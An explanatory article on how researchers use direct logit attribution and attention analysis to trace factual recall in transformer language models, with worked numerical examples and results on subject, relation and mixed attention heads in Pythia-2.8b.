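# Attention knockouts and direct logit attribution in transformer factual recall

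## Factual recall prompts and how attention heads write to the output

In factual recall, a language model completes a statement about a named thing with the word that makes it true. Researchers usually pose the statement as an unfinished sentence, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a prompt from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023). That paper mostly studies Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which gives "Italy" the highest score of any next word. In this example, "The Colosseum" is the subject, "is in the country of" is the relation, and "Italy" is the attribute.

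The model makes its prediction at the last word, "of". That word alone doesn't indicate a country, so information about the Colosseum, and about the fact that the sentence calls for a country, has to move there from the earlier words. Researchers trace this movement with two methods. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to the score of a word such as "Italy" during a normal run of the model. Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another and measures how the prediction changes.

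### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, whose vocabularies hold about 50,000 tokens each. The name "Pietro Mennea" is four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". An attribute can also span several tokens. If the model's next token is "Wash", the start of "Washington", Geva and colleagues count "Wash" as the attribute.

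The model first turns every token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

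Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The vector after the last layer is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's updates at that position, and most of what follows depends on this.

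Components read from the residual stream and write to it, but the stream itself does no computation. What a component writes stays there unless a later one writes the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier layers wrote in this way. An update can therefore be large when a component writes it, even if little of it remains after the final layer.

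The MLP processes each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other positions. It seems to contribute to recall mainly at the subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, added random noise to the subject's embeddings, and then restored the original values of selected updates to see which recovered the prediction. The noise lowered the probability of the correct token by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last subject token, restoring a run of middle-layer MLP updates recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention updates recovered at most 1.6.

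Geva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They converted the residual stream at the last subject token into a list of its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and counted how many were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", the list from GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLP updates at that position reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. So by the middle layers, the vector at the end of "The Colosseum" probably contains a lot of information about the Colosseum, though, as they caution, a list of top tokens is only an approximate reading of a middle-layer vector.

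### Where a head reads and what it copies

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Programmers usually implement the heads as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting the matrix into one block per head and summing the separate outputs gives exactly the same result. Each head therefore adds its own vector to the residual stream and can be studied separately.

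What a head does splits into two operations. The first settles where it reads. From the vector at the reading position the head computes a query, and from the vector at every available position it computes a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight that position receives. The weights are positive and sum to one, and together they form the attention pattern. The second operation settles what the head copies. One matrix, $W_V$, compresses the vector at each source position into a much smaller one, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and another, $W_O$, expands the result back to the full width of the stream. Their product is the value-output map. At the final token, position $N$, the head writes

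$$h_N = \sum_{j \le N} A_{N,j}\; W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{N,j}$ is the weight that the final token gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at that position when the head reads it.

Suppose a head at "of" puts a weight of 0.6 on the last token of "Colosseum", 0.3 on "country" and 0.1 on everything else. It then writes the sum of 0.6 times the mapped Colosseum vector, 0.3 times the mapped "country" vector and a small remainder. If the map turns the Colosseum vector into one that favours "Italy", the head raises the score of "Italy". If the map instead picks out the age of buildings, the same weight of 0.6 has no effect on that score, so the attention pattern alone is not enough to determine what a head contributes.

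Where a head attends and what it copies can be separated algebraically, but both depend on the residual stream, which makes results harder to interpret. By the later layers, the vector at "of" may already hold information about the relation, so the relation can affect where a head attends even if everything the head copies comes from the subject. The vector at "country" may also hold facts about the Colosseum, because the token comes after the subject and earlier heads may have written those facts into it. A head that reads from a relation token may therefore be picking up subject information indirectly.

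Information cannot flow from later positions to earlier ones, because these models apply a mask that lets each position read only from itself and the positions before it. At every layer, the vector at the end of "The Colosseum" is therefore the same whether the sentence continues "is in the country of" or "is in the city of". Since the subject's vectors cannot depend on which fact the sentence will require, the model has to select that fact at a later position.

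### From a vector to a ranked list

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final token with layer normalisation and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. Apart from the rescaling, the logit of "Italy" is the dot product of the residual stream with the unembedding vector for "Italy". Because the stream is a sum, this dot product can be split into contributions from each head and each MLP, which direct logit attribution measures. The only complication is the rescaling, because its size depends on the whole sum rather than on any single component.

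A head's output can affect the prediction directly through the unembedding. It can also do so indirectly, because all later layers receive it through the residual stream and may amplify it, pass it on or counteract it.

The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. This is why Chughtai and colleagues measure a component's contribution to a token relative to its average contribution over the vocabulary.

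Sorting the vocabulary by logit gives every token a rank, and a higher number means a worse place. Papers differ on where to start counting:

- Geva and colleagues count from 1, so that the model's first choice has rank 1.
- Chughtai and colleagues count from 0, so that rank 1 belongs to the runner-up.

A fall of five places is the same under either convention, but when a single rank near the top is reported, the reader needs to know which convention was used to tell whether the model was right.

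Ranks also don't show how much more probable one token is than another. Meng and colleagues used prompts that GPT-2 XL continued with the correct attribute when always choosing its most probable token. The average probability of that token was only 27.0%. A model can rank the right answer first while giving it a low probability, and a modest shift in logits may then be enough to lower that answer's rank.

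### Subject tokens, relation tokens and the final token

Researchers sort the positions of a prompt into groups to describe where information comes from. Chughtai and colleagues use four groups. The prefix is whatever precedes the subject, usually the word "Fact:", which they add because it slightly improves the model's performance. In the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject tokens are "The Colosseum", the relation tokens are "is in the country of", and END is the final token, "of".

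The word "of" therefore belongs to two groups, as the last relation token and as the final token. This matters because a head at the final token can attend to its own position, and taken literally, the definitions count whatever it reads there as coming from the relation. But by the upper layers, that position has collected information from the whole prompt, including the subject. Geva and colleagues avoid the overlap by treating the last position as its own group. They split the other tokens into the subject and the rest, which they take to express the relation. In their prompt "The headquarter of WWE is in", the opening words "The headquarter of" are relation tokens even though they come before the subject.

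Completing "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" requires both the subject and the relation. The subject alone also fits Rome and "ancient", and the relation alone also fits Spain and France. Chughtai and colleagues define two sets of attributes. The subject's set contains attributes that are true of the subject under some relation, and the relation's set contains attributes that are true of some subject under that relation. The correct attribute is in both. The table gives the ranks, counted from 0, that Pythia-2.8b assigned to the correct attribute and to the highest-ranked wrong attributes from each set.

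| Prompt (after "Fact:") | Correct attribute | Others that fit the subject | Others that fit the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy (0) | Rome (2), ancient (33), ruins (97) | Albania (1), Egypt (13), Greece (15) |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France (0) | Paris (2), Europe (12), Seine River (347) | Belgium (1), China (13), Germany (14) |
| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football (0) | quarterback (4), NFL (23), Gisele Bündchen (34) | golf (2), baseball (3), hockey (5) |
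| England has the capital city of | London (0) | Queen Elizabeth (219), English (236), football (337) | Kuala Lumpur (35), Beijing (40), Dublin (43) |

In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, rank 33 for "ancient" is high for a word that cannot name a country. Chughtai and colleagues take such high-ranking wrong answers as a strong hint that the model adds separate contributions from the subject and the relation. "Rome" and "Paris" are weaker evidence, because they are so closely tied to the right answers that anything favouring "Italy" may also raise "Rome". No listed alternative comes close to the top in the England row, which shows how much prompts differ. The sets are also incomplete, since the researchers had GPT-4 draft the lists of attributes and then pruned them by hand.

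### CounterFact and hand-written prompts

Many recall studies draw their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test whether a single fact inside a model can be edited. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true statement with a false one that an edit should install. A record also holds paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects, which show whether an edit carries over to new wordings and leaves other facts alone. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the prompt "Paris is located in" has the paraphrase "is situated in" and the neighbouring subject Marseille. Recall studies mostly need only the true statement. The data came from Wikidata and ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased factual prompts, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). CounterFact is still used in work on knowledge editing,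 such as *REACT* (2025).

Chughtai and colleagues found the existing datasets unsuitable, so they wrote their own prompts. They wanted the subject and relation to determine a single answer, whereas "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris" or "France". Synonyms such as "football" and "soccer" caused the same problem. They also tried to avoid facts that a model can get by copying, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House, and facts that can be inferred from a name, such as the gender of someone called Michael. These requirements kept the set small. They report 106 prompts over ten relations, although the numbers of subjects they list per relation add up to 93. Only seven of those subjects go with "is in the country of".

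Whatever the source, researchers usually keep only the prompts that the model gets right. Geva and colleagues required the correct attribute to be the model's top token, which left 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. Chughtai and colleagues accepted any prompt with the attribute among the ten highest logits, though in most of theirs it ranks first. This filter makes sense because researchers can't study how a model retrieves a fact unless it does retrieve it, but it limits the findings to successful recall. It also biases any experiment that scores an intervention by rank. An attribute that starts in first place can only stay there or fall, so almost any damage to the model will lower the score on these prompts, even if it doesn't affect the recall mechanism.

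## How direct logit attribution is calculated

The rank of "Italy" measures how well the model did overall. Direct logit attribution (DLA) shows which components were responsible by splitting a token's logit into the amounts that each component's own output adds. It can be calculated for any attention head or MLP and any token in the vocabulary, from one ordinary run of the model with nothing blocked or removed.

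### From whole layers to single heads

The method grew out of the logit lens, a technique from 2020. A model normally applies its unembedding only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier, for example to the residual stream after layer 12, to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open model families. Even where the lens appears to work, its output can be hard to interpret because a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

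A lens reading at layer 12 also combines everything the model has added to the residual stream up to that point. Elhage and colleagues argued that it is better to study the individual terms of this sum than the running total. They multiplied a single head's output by the unembedding and called the result for the next token the head's "logit effect".

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the same projection to study one task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Their prompts introduced two people and stopped just before one of their names. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". For each head they suspected of copying names, they took the dot product of the head's output with each name's unembedding vector. Over 500 samples, the correlation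 between a head's attention to a name and the dot product for that name was above 0.81.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines direct logit attribution as the projection of one layer's output into vocabulary space. Studies of factual recall usually apply it more finely, to single attention heads and sometimes to single source tokens.

### Splitting the final logit

At the final token, position $N$, the residual stream after the last layer $L$ is the sum of the original embedding, every head's output and every MLP's output:

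$$x_N^{L} = x_N^{0} + \sum_{\ell,h} h_N^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m_N^{\ell}$$

Without normalisation, each head's contribution to the logit of a token $y$ would be the dot product of its output with that token's column of the unembedding. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this simpler form for small models without MLPs.

Most models normalise the stream first. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2 and Pythia, does this in three steps:

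1. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry.
2. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the entries, $\sigma$.
3. It multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.

Subtracting the average and applying the gain are linear operations, so they can be absorbed into the unembedding column, giving an adjusted column $w_y$. The bias adds a constant $b_y$ to the logit of each token $y$ and doesn't come from any head or MLP. The remaining step, division by $\sigma$, is not linear because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream.

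DLA deals with this by recording $\sigma$ during the run and treating it as a fixed number. The logit then splits into

$$\text{logit}(y) = b_y + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big( w_y \cdot x_N^{0} + \sum_{\ell,h} w_y \cdot h_N^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} w_y \cdot m_N^{\ell} \Big)$$

and the DLA of one head for token $y$ is $w_y \cdot h_N^{\ell,h} / \sigma$.

The shares and the constant add up exactly to the logit that the model computed. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) gives the same decomposition for RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that rescales the stream without subtracting the average. It is an error, though, to read a head's share as the amount the logit would lose without that head, because removing the head would also change $\sigma$ and might change the outputs of later components.

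A component's share of a logit can be negative. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a model that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. Some of the model's heads lower the logits of digits already present in a particular column and raise the logits of missing digits. A head can therefore make the right answer more likely by lowering the logits of wrong answers, even if it adds nothing to the right answer's logit.

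### Which scale to divide by

Papers don't all write the normalisation step in the same way. In their appendix, Chughtai and colleagues give the DLA of a head as

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h_N^{\ell,h})\, W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Taken literally, this divides the head's output by its own standard deviation instead of by $\sigma$. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes the procedure in the same order, first normalising the head's vector and then multiplying by the unembedding.

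The choice of normalisation scale makes a large difference to DLA. Suppose two heads write vectors that point in the same direction, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 0.1. Dividing both by the full run's scale gives the larger output ten times the DLA of the smaller one. Normalising each output separately gives them equal DLA, so a head that barely affects the residual stream looks as important as one that strongly affects it. The attributions also no longer add up to the logit.

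Chughtai and colleagues probably used the full run's scale, despite the formula. They say that LayerNorm reduces to "just a scaling factor" for their purposes. They also attribute some of the variation in a head's DLA between prompts to the changing norm of the accumulated residual stream. That norm would not affect the DLA if they had normalised each head's output separately.

Some papers omit the scale. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their dot products were not properly scaled, but reported that attempts to approximate the normalisation were complicated and gave similar correlations. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also omits it. This is mostly harmless when comparing heads on a single prompt, since $\sigma$ would divide all of their shares by the same number. It matters more across prompts, because if a head writes the same vector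 on two prompts and $\sigma$ is twice as large on one, the head's true share of the logit is half as large on that prompt.

Another option is to use the derivative of the normalisation, which estimates how the logit would change if a head's output grew slightly, including the effect of the resulting change in $\sigma$. But these estimates don't add up to the logit. With RMSNorm, they sum to zero over all components, because scaling the whole stream doesn't change the normalised vector. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from this derivative but drops it for simplicity, so its score is a plain dot product.

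### Splitting a head's share by source token

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its DLA can be split again. The share that comes from source position $j$ is

$$\text{DLA}_j(y) = \frac{A_{N,j}}{\sigma}\; w_y \cdot W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_j$$

where $A_{N,j}$ is the attention weight and $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalised copy of the residual stream that the head reads at that position. Adding up the shares of all subject tokens gives the head's subject contribution, and doing the same for the relation tokens gives its relation contribution. Together with anything the head read from the prefix, they make up its whole DLA, apart from any constant bias in the head.

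Chughtai and colleagues introduced this calculation for factual recall, building on the observation by Elhage and colleagues that a head's output is linear in its input once its attention weights are fixed. Their formula again puts LayerNorm around each term. Taking this literally would be worse here, because LayerNorm gives practically the same result for a vector and for 0.6 times that vector, so the attention weight would cancel out. A token with 1% of the head's attention would count as much as if it had 60%. Dividing every term by the shared $\sigma$ instead preserves the attention weights.

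Zeng and colleagues apply the same split to longer prompts in which a system instruction conflicts with a user's instruction. They add up each head's contributions from each instruction, select the heads in which the user's instruction outweighs the system's, and rescale what those heads copy from each. On tests with such conflicts, the share of answers that followed the system instruction rose from under 18% to as much as 92%. This suggests that the split can be used to find heads worth editing, although the improvement also depends on how those heads are edited.

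A source position represents the word at that position less reliably in longer prompts. Chughtai and colleagues think the division between subject and relation mostly makes sense for their short prompts, but warn that it could mislead in longer ones, where models move information around and may store it on intermediate tokens.

### A worked example with two heads

Suppose head 1 gives the last subject token of the Colosseum prompt an attention weight of 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 2. The vector the head copies from that token has a dot product of 10 with the column for "Italy", 2 with the column for "Spain" and 22 with the column for "Rome". Multiplying each by 0.5 and dividing by 2 gives contributions of 2.5, 0.5 and 5.5.

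Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a head that raises the logits of all 50,000 tokens by 0.5 doesn't make any of them more likely. Mean-centring removes this shared amount from these numbers by subtracting the head's average contribution over the whole vocabulary. If that average is 0.5, the centred contributions are 2, 0 and 5. In the formula, mean-centring replaces $w_y$ with $w_y - \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of all the adjusted columns.

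The table shows these three numbers together with invented values for the rest of the model. All are centred contributions.

| Contribution | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, from subject tokens | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Head 1, from relation tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head 2, from subject tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 2, from relation tokens | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Everything else | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Final centred logit | 8 | 5 | 6 |

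Head 1 contributes 3 to "Italy", 1 to "Spain" and 5 to "Rome", so on its own it would make "Rome" the top answer. Head 2 contributes 3, 3 and 0, so on its own it would tie "Italy" with "Spain". Together they contribute 6, 4 and 5, which makes "Italy" the top answer. Chughtai and colleagues call this kind of computation additive, because different components each contribute to several answers and the sum is highest for the correct one. They compare it to a test for divisibility by 6 that gives one point to every even number and one to every multiple of 3, then requires more than 1.5 points. A number that meets only one condition scores 1, so only multiples of 6 pass.

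The split by source token also reveals a cancellation. Head 2 slightly raises the logit for "Rome" through what it reads from the subject and lowers it by the same amount through what it reads from the relation, so its total DLA of zero for "Rome" hides both effects.

### Logit, logit difference, probability and rank

The same change can look helpful, harmful or irrelevant depending on how researchers measure it. The next table starts with "everything else" from the example and adds the contributions of head 1, then those of head 2. The probabilities assume that the three candidates are the only possible answers, and the ranks count from 0. The table sums the numbers above with $\sigma$ held fixed, so it doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed a head.

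| Measure for "Italy" | Everything else | Plus head 1 | Plus heads 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred logit | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Logit difference, Italy minus Spain | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit difference, Italy minus Rome | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Probability | 58% | 27% | 84% |
| Rank | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding head 1 raises the logit of "Italy" by 3 but raises that of "Rome" by even more, so "Italy" falls from first place to second and loses more than half of its probability. A centred logit does not show this change because it compares a token with the average of the whole vocabulary, and nearly all of those words were never serious candidates.

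Head 2 adds 3 to the logits of both countries, so it doesn't change the gap between "Italy" and "Spain". Someone who measured only that gap would conclude that the head was irrelevant, even though it puts "Italy" back ahead of "Rome". Mean-centring avoids this problem because countries are a small part of the vocabulary, so a head that raises only their logits still raises them relative to the average.

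Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Chughtai and colleagues object that this difference isolates how the model chooses between the names but leaves out how it works out that the next word should be a name. Across 100,000 examples in the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. On a single prompt, that difference would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so much of the rest probably went to words other than the two names, and the logit difference doesn't measure that probability.

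Researchers often use the difference between two tokens' logits. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, this equals the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities, and measuring it amounts to projecting the residual stream onto a single direction. It can therefore be split exactly among heads, as a centred logit can. The result depends on which wrong answer the researchers choose for comparison, and for factual recall one wrong answer is rarely enough. Chughtai and colleagues plot each head's contribution to the correct attribute beside its average contribution to five other attributes that fit the relation. Such a plot would show that head 2 favours countries in general.

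A token's probability is the model's final output, and it depends on the logits of all the other tokens. But it can't be split into a sum of contributions from each head, because the effect of a logit increase depends on the token's initial probability. Raising a token's logit by 1 with the others fixed moves its probability from 50% to about 73%, but from 99% only to about 99.6%. A head can therefore appear unimportant on an easy prompt simply because the other heads have already made the answer nearly certain.

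Rank also depends on every competing token, but it discards the distances between their logits. A large increase in the logit of a token that is already first leaves its rank unchanged. Lower in the list, where many tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny increase might move a token up by hundreds of places. Papers use "rank" for both a token's position in the model's output, which depends on every component, and its position in one head's DLA, which comes from sorting the vocabulary by that head's contributions alone. In the example, "Italy" is first in the output and second in the list for head 1.

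### What the calculation leaves out

DLA measures only the direct path from a component's output to the unembedding. If a head writes that the prompt concerns a country, and a later MLP responds by raising the logits of countries, DLA attributes the whole increase to the MLP. The head's own attribution may be close to zero, even if the MLP would not have raised those logits without it. A later component may also erase what the head wrote, but DLA still gives the head its full attribution.

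The meaning of "direct" varies somewhat between papers. Wang and colleagues also measured direct effects by replacing a head's output with its output on a different sentence. They held the other attention heads fixed but let the later MLPs respond, so their direct effects include routes that DLA excludes.

DLA can also be misleading for heads in early layers, because many later layers still process their output before the unembedding is applied. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* finds that the plain projection is biased for these heads and proposes a correction based on the tuned lens, which learns a separate mapping from each layer's representations to the final layer's. A low DLA for an early head is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

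DLA also takes the attention weights as given. Elhage and colleagues describe this as freezing the attention patterns, which means running the model once to record where each head attends, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In a model without MLPs or normalisation, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. This makes it easy to analyse how heads copy information, but the calculation doesn't show why they attend where they do.

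In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small's answer depends on where the heads that copy names attend. Another group of heads writes information into the queries of these heads, which turns their attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of this second group with outputs from sentences in which Mary was the giver and John the recipient. The average logit difference went from 3.55 in favour of "Mary" to 3.16 in favour of "John". The heads in the second group did not have large direct effects on the logits, so a ranking by DLA alone would probably have missed them.

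In the Colosseum prompt, the relation can affect where a head attends even if the head copies only from the subject. DLA by source token would then attribute the head's whole contribution to the subject and miss the relation's effect.

### Attributing the attention pattern

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting up the attention scores. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, before the softmax turns it into a weight. The score is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the reading position, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the source position, and $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices.

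They first describe each stream as a sum of features, which are recurring directions found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. Some of these have fairly clear meanings, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If the features at the reading position are $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and those at the source position are $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score becomes

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

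Each term is the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. The features are paired because the score depends on both the query and the key. As in DLA, the terms add up to the full quantity. The researchers also calculate how much each head carries from a feature at one position to a feature in the next layer. This closely resembles DLA by source token, with a later feature in place of a vocabulary token.

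One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier version of the method could show only that the model copied the name from the first "Sally", not why it attended there. The new analysis suggested that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" for roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and only in the calculation of where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

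This test supports their account more strongly than the decomposition alone could, because changing the proposed cause changed the prediction. They had to intervene on many heads at once, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. This suggests that other heads had been compensating.

The method explains scores rather than attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend strongly to "Colosseum" because that token scores high or because the others score low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the other positions' scores too, but they have to search by hand for the ones that mattered. The error terms can also hide part of the explanation. Their closest example to factual recall is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found that certain heads attend to the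 option the model has marked as correct, but they couldn't fully work out how the model had identified 1945 because of the error terms.

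## What attribution shows across the heads of a model

In the worked example, one invented head favoured attributes of the Colosseum and another favoured countries. Chughtai and colleagues looked for the same division among the real heads of Pythia-2.8b. Their hand-written prompts cover ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the primary macronutrient of", with 6 to 15 subjects each. For each prompt, they split the heads' DLA for the correct attribute into contributions from the subject tokens and the relation tokens.

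### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues sort heads separately for each relation. They average a head's subject contribution over all the prompts with that relation, do the same for its relation contribution, and compare the two averages:

- In a subject head, the subject contribution is more than ten times the relation contribution.
- In a relation head, the relation contribution is more than ten times the subject contribution.
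- Mixed heads are all the rest.

They call the position of these boundaries "somewhat arbitrary" and the edge of the mixed group fuzzy. For example, they class L26H8 (head 8 in layer 26) as mixed. On the Colosseum prompt, it adds 0.963 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject and 0.109 from the relation, a ratio of about 9. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, it adds 1.815 and 0.086 to the logit of "France", a ratio of about 21. The label comes from an average over only seven landmarks, so a slightly different set or a lower threshold might have changed it.

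L17H2 is a subject head for "is in the country of". To see what it copies, Chughtai and colleagues took the vector at the last subject token and applied the head's value-output map, followed by the unembedding. This treats the head as if it gave that token all of its attention. For "The Colosseum", the top tokens include "Italy", "Rome", "Roman" and "Italian". For "The Taj Mahal", they are "India" and "Indian".

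The most important relation head on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" has "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country" as its top tokens, followed by "England". "France" comes eleventh. The head raises the logits of many countries, whichever landmark the prompt mentions.

L23H22 is a mixed head. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" is its top token from both sources, with 0.960 from the subject and 0.304 from the relation. The relation result is surprising because the words "is in the country of" don't indicate Italy. The head's top token from the relation is "France" for the Eiffel Tower and "India" for the Taj Mahal, so a fixed preference for Italy can't explain the result. Information about the subject has probably moved into the relation tokens before this head attends to them.

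### Categories and misfiring

Heads specialise, but their specialties don't match relations neatly. Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 random CounterFact prompts through the model, collected the tokens to which each important head contributed most, and described each head by hand. They described L21H9, a subject head for sports, as "Hedonism, wealth, sport, violence". Its top tokens include "beer", "tennis", "gun" and "stock". It gives "tennis" for a tennis player and "fight" for the Colosseum.

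L13H31 is a relation head for both sports and countries. Its top tokens are words such as "locations", "places" and "positions". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it raises the logits of sports because the names of sports also begin the names of places, as in "basketball stadium". This is a plausible reading of the token list, but they did not test it.

A specialised head can also respond to the wrong feature of a subject. L17H17 is a subject head for countries. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, its top tokens are "Jordan" and "Nile", so it seems to respond to his surname as if it were the country's name.

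Many subject heads copy the same attributes whatever the relation, so they also contribute attributes that don't answer the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the logit for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and it would explain why words such as "ancient" rank so high after the Colosseum prompt.

L18H25 appears to specialise in transport and consumables, yet it is the eighth most important mixed head on the sports and country prompts. For Mike Trout, a baseball player, its top token is "Golf". For Tom Brady, its second-ranked token from the subject is "luggage", though with a contribution of only 0.008. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the head's apparent importance to words that belong to both sports and transport, such as "Golf", which is also a car, and "track", which is also a railway. A head can therefore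 rank highly by DLA without storing or retrieving anything about the athlete.

### How much each type contributes

Averaged across relations, 37% of the ten heads with the largest DLA on each prompt were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed heads, but the proportions varied considerably between relations. The top ten for "is in the country of" included four subject, two relation and four mixed heads, while the top ten for "plays the sport of" included two subject, one relation and seven mixed heads.

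Chughtai and colleagues also divided up the mean-centred logit of the correct attribute. Subject heads supplied 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These percentages are hard to interpret because they leave out several components that lowered the logit, and the paper doesn't report the number or strength of those components. If some components add 10 to a logit and others subtract 4, the final value is 6, and a head that adds 2 supplies 20% of the additions but 33% of the final value.

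The MLPs have the largest share even though they do little to select the right answer. At the final token, they raise the logits of many attributes that fit the relation, and the correct one tends to rise less than the others. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the MLPs together raise "Niger" the most, followed by a fragment that Chughtai and colleagues read as the start of "Burkina Faso". "France" isn't among the top tokens they list. For the capital of England, the list begins with "Budapest" and "Oslo".

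So a component's share of the correct logit combines two effects. The MLPs make countries more likely than other words, which "France" needs to rank first, but they don't favour France over Niger. The 18% from subject heads does more to separate the correct country from the others.

### Removing the direct contributions

To test whether the model's predictions depended on each type of component, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits and measured the loss. They left its effects on later components in place, because removing a component entirely can trigger self-repair, in which other components make up for it. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct attribute a lower probability. Their results cover eight of the ten relations:

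| Relation | Loss before removal | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
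| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

Every removal raised the loss, but by very different amounts. Removing the subject heads raised it by 17% for sports and by 250% for the countries of landmarks. If the loss is the usual average of negative natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct attribute fell from about 51% to 45% for sports, and from about 60% to 17% for countries. Part of this difference may come from the number of heads removed, since sports had two subject heads among the top ten and countries had four.

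The most important component type varied by relation. Removing the MLPs hurt performance most for four relations, removing the relation heads for two, and removing the subject heads or the mixed heads for one each. Removing the relation heads had little effect for macronutrients but multiplied the loss by about eight for countries.

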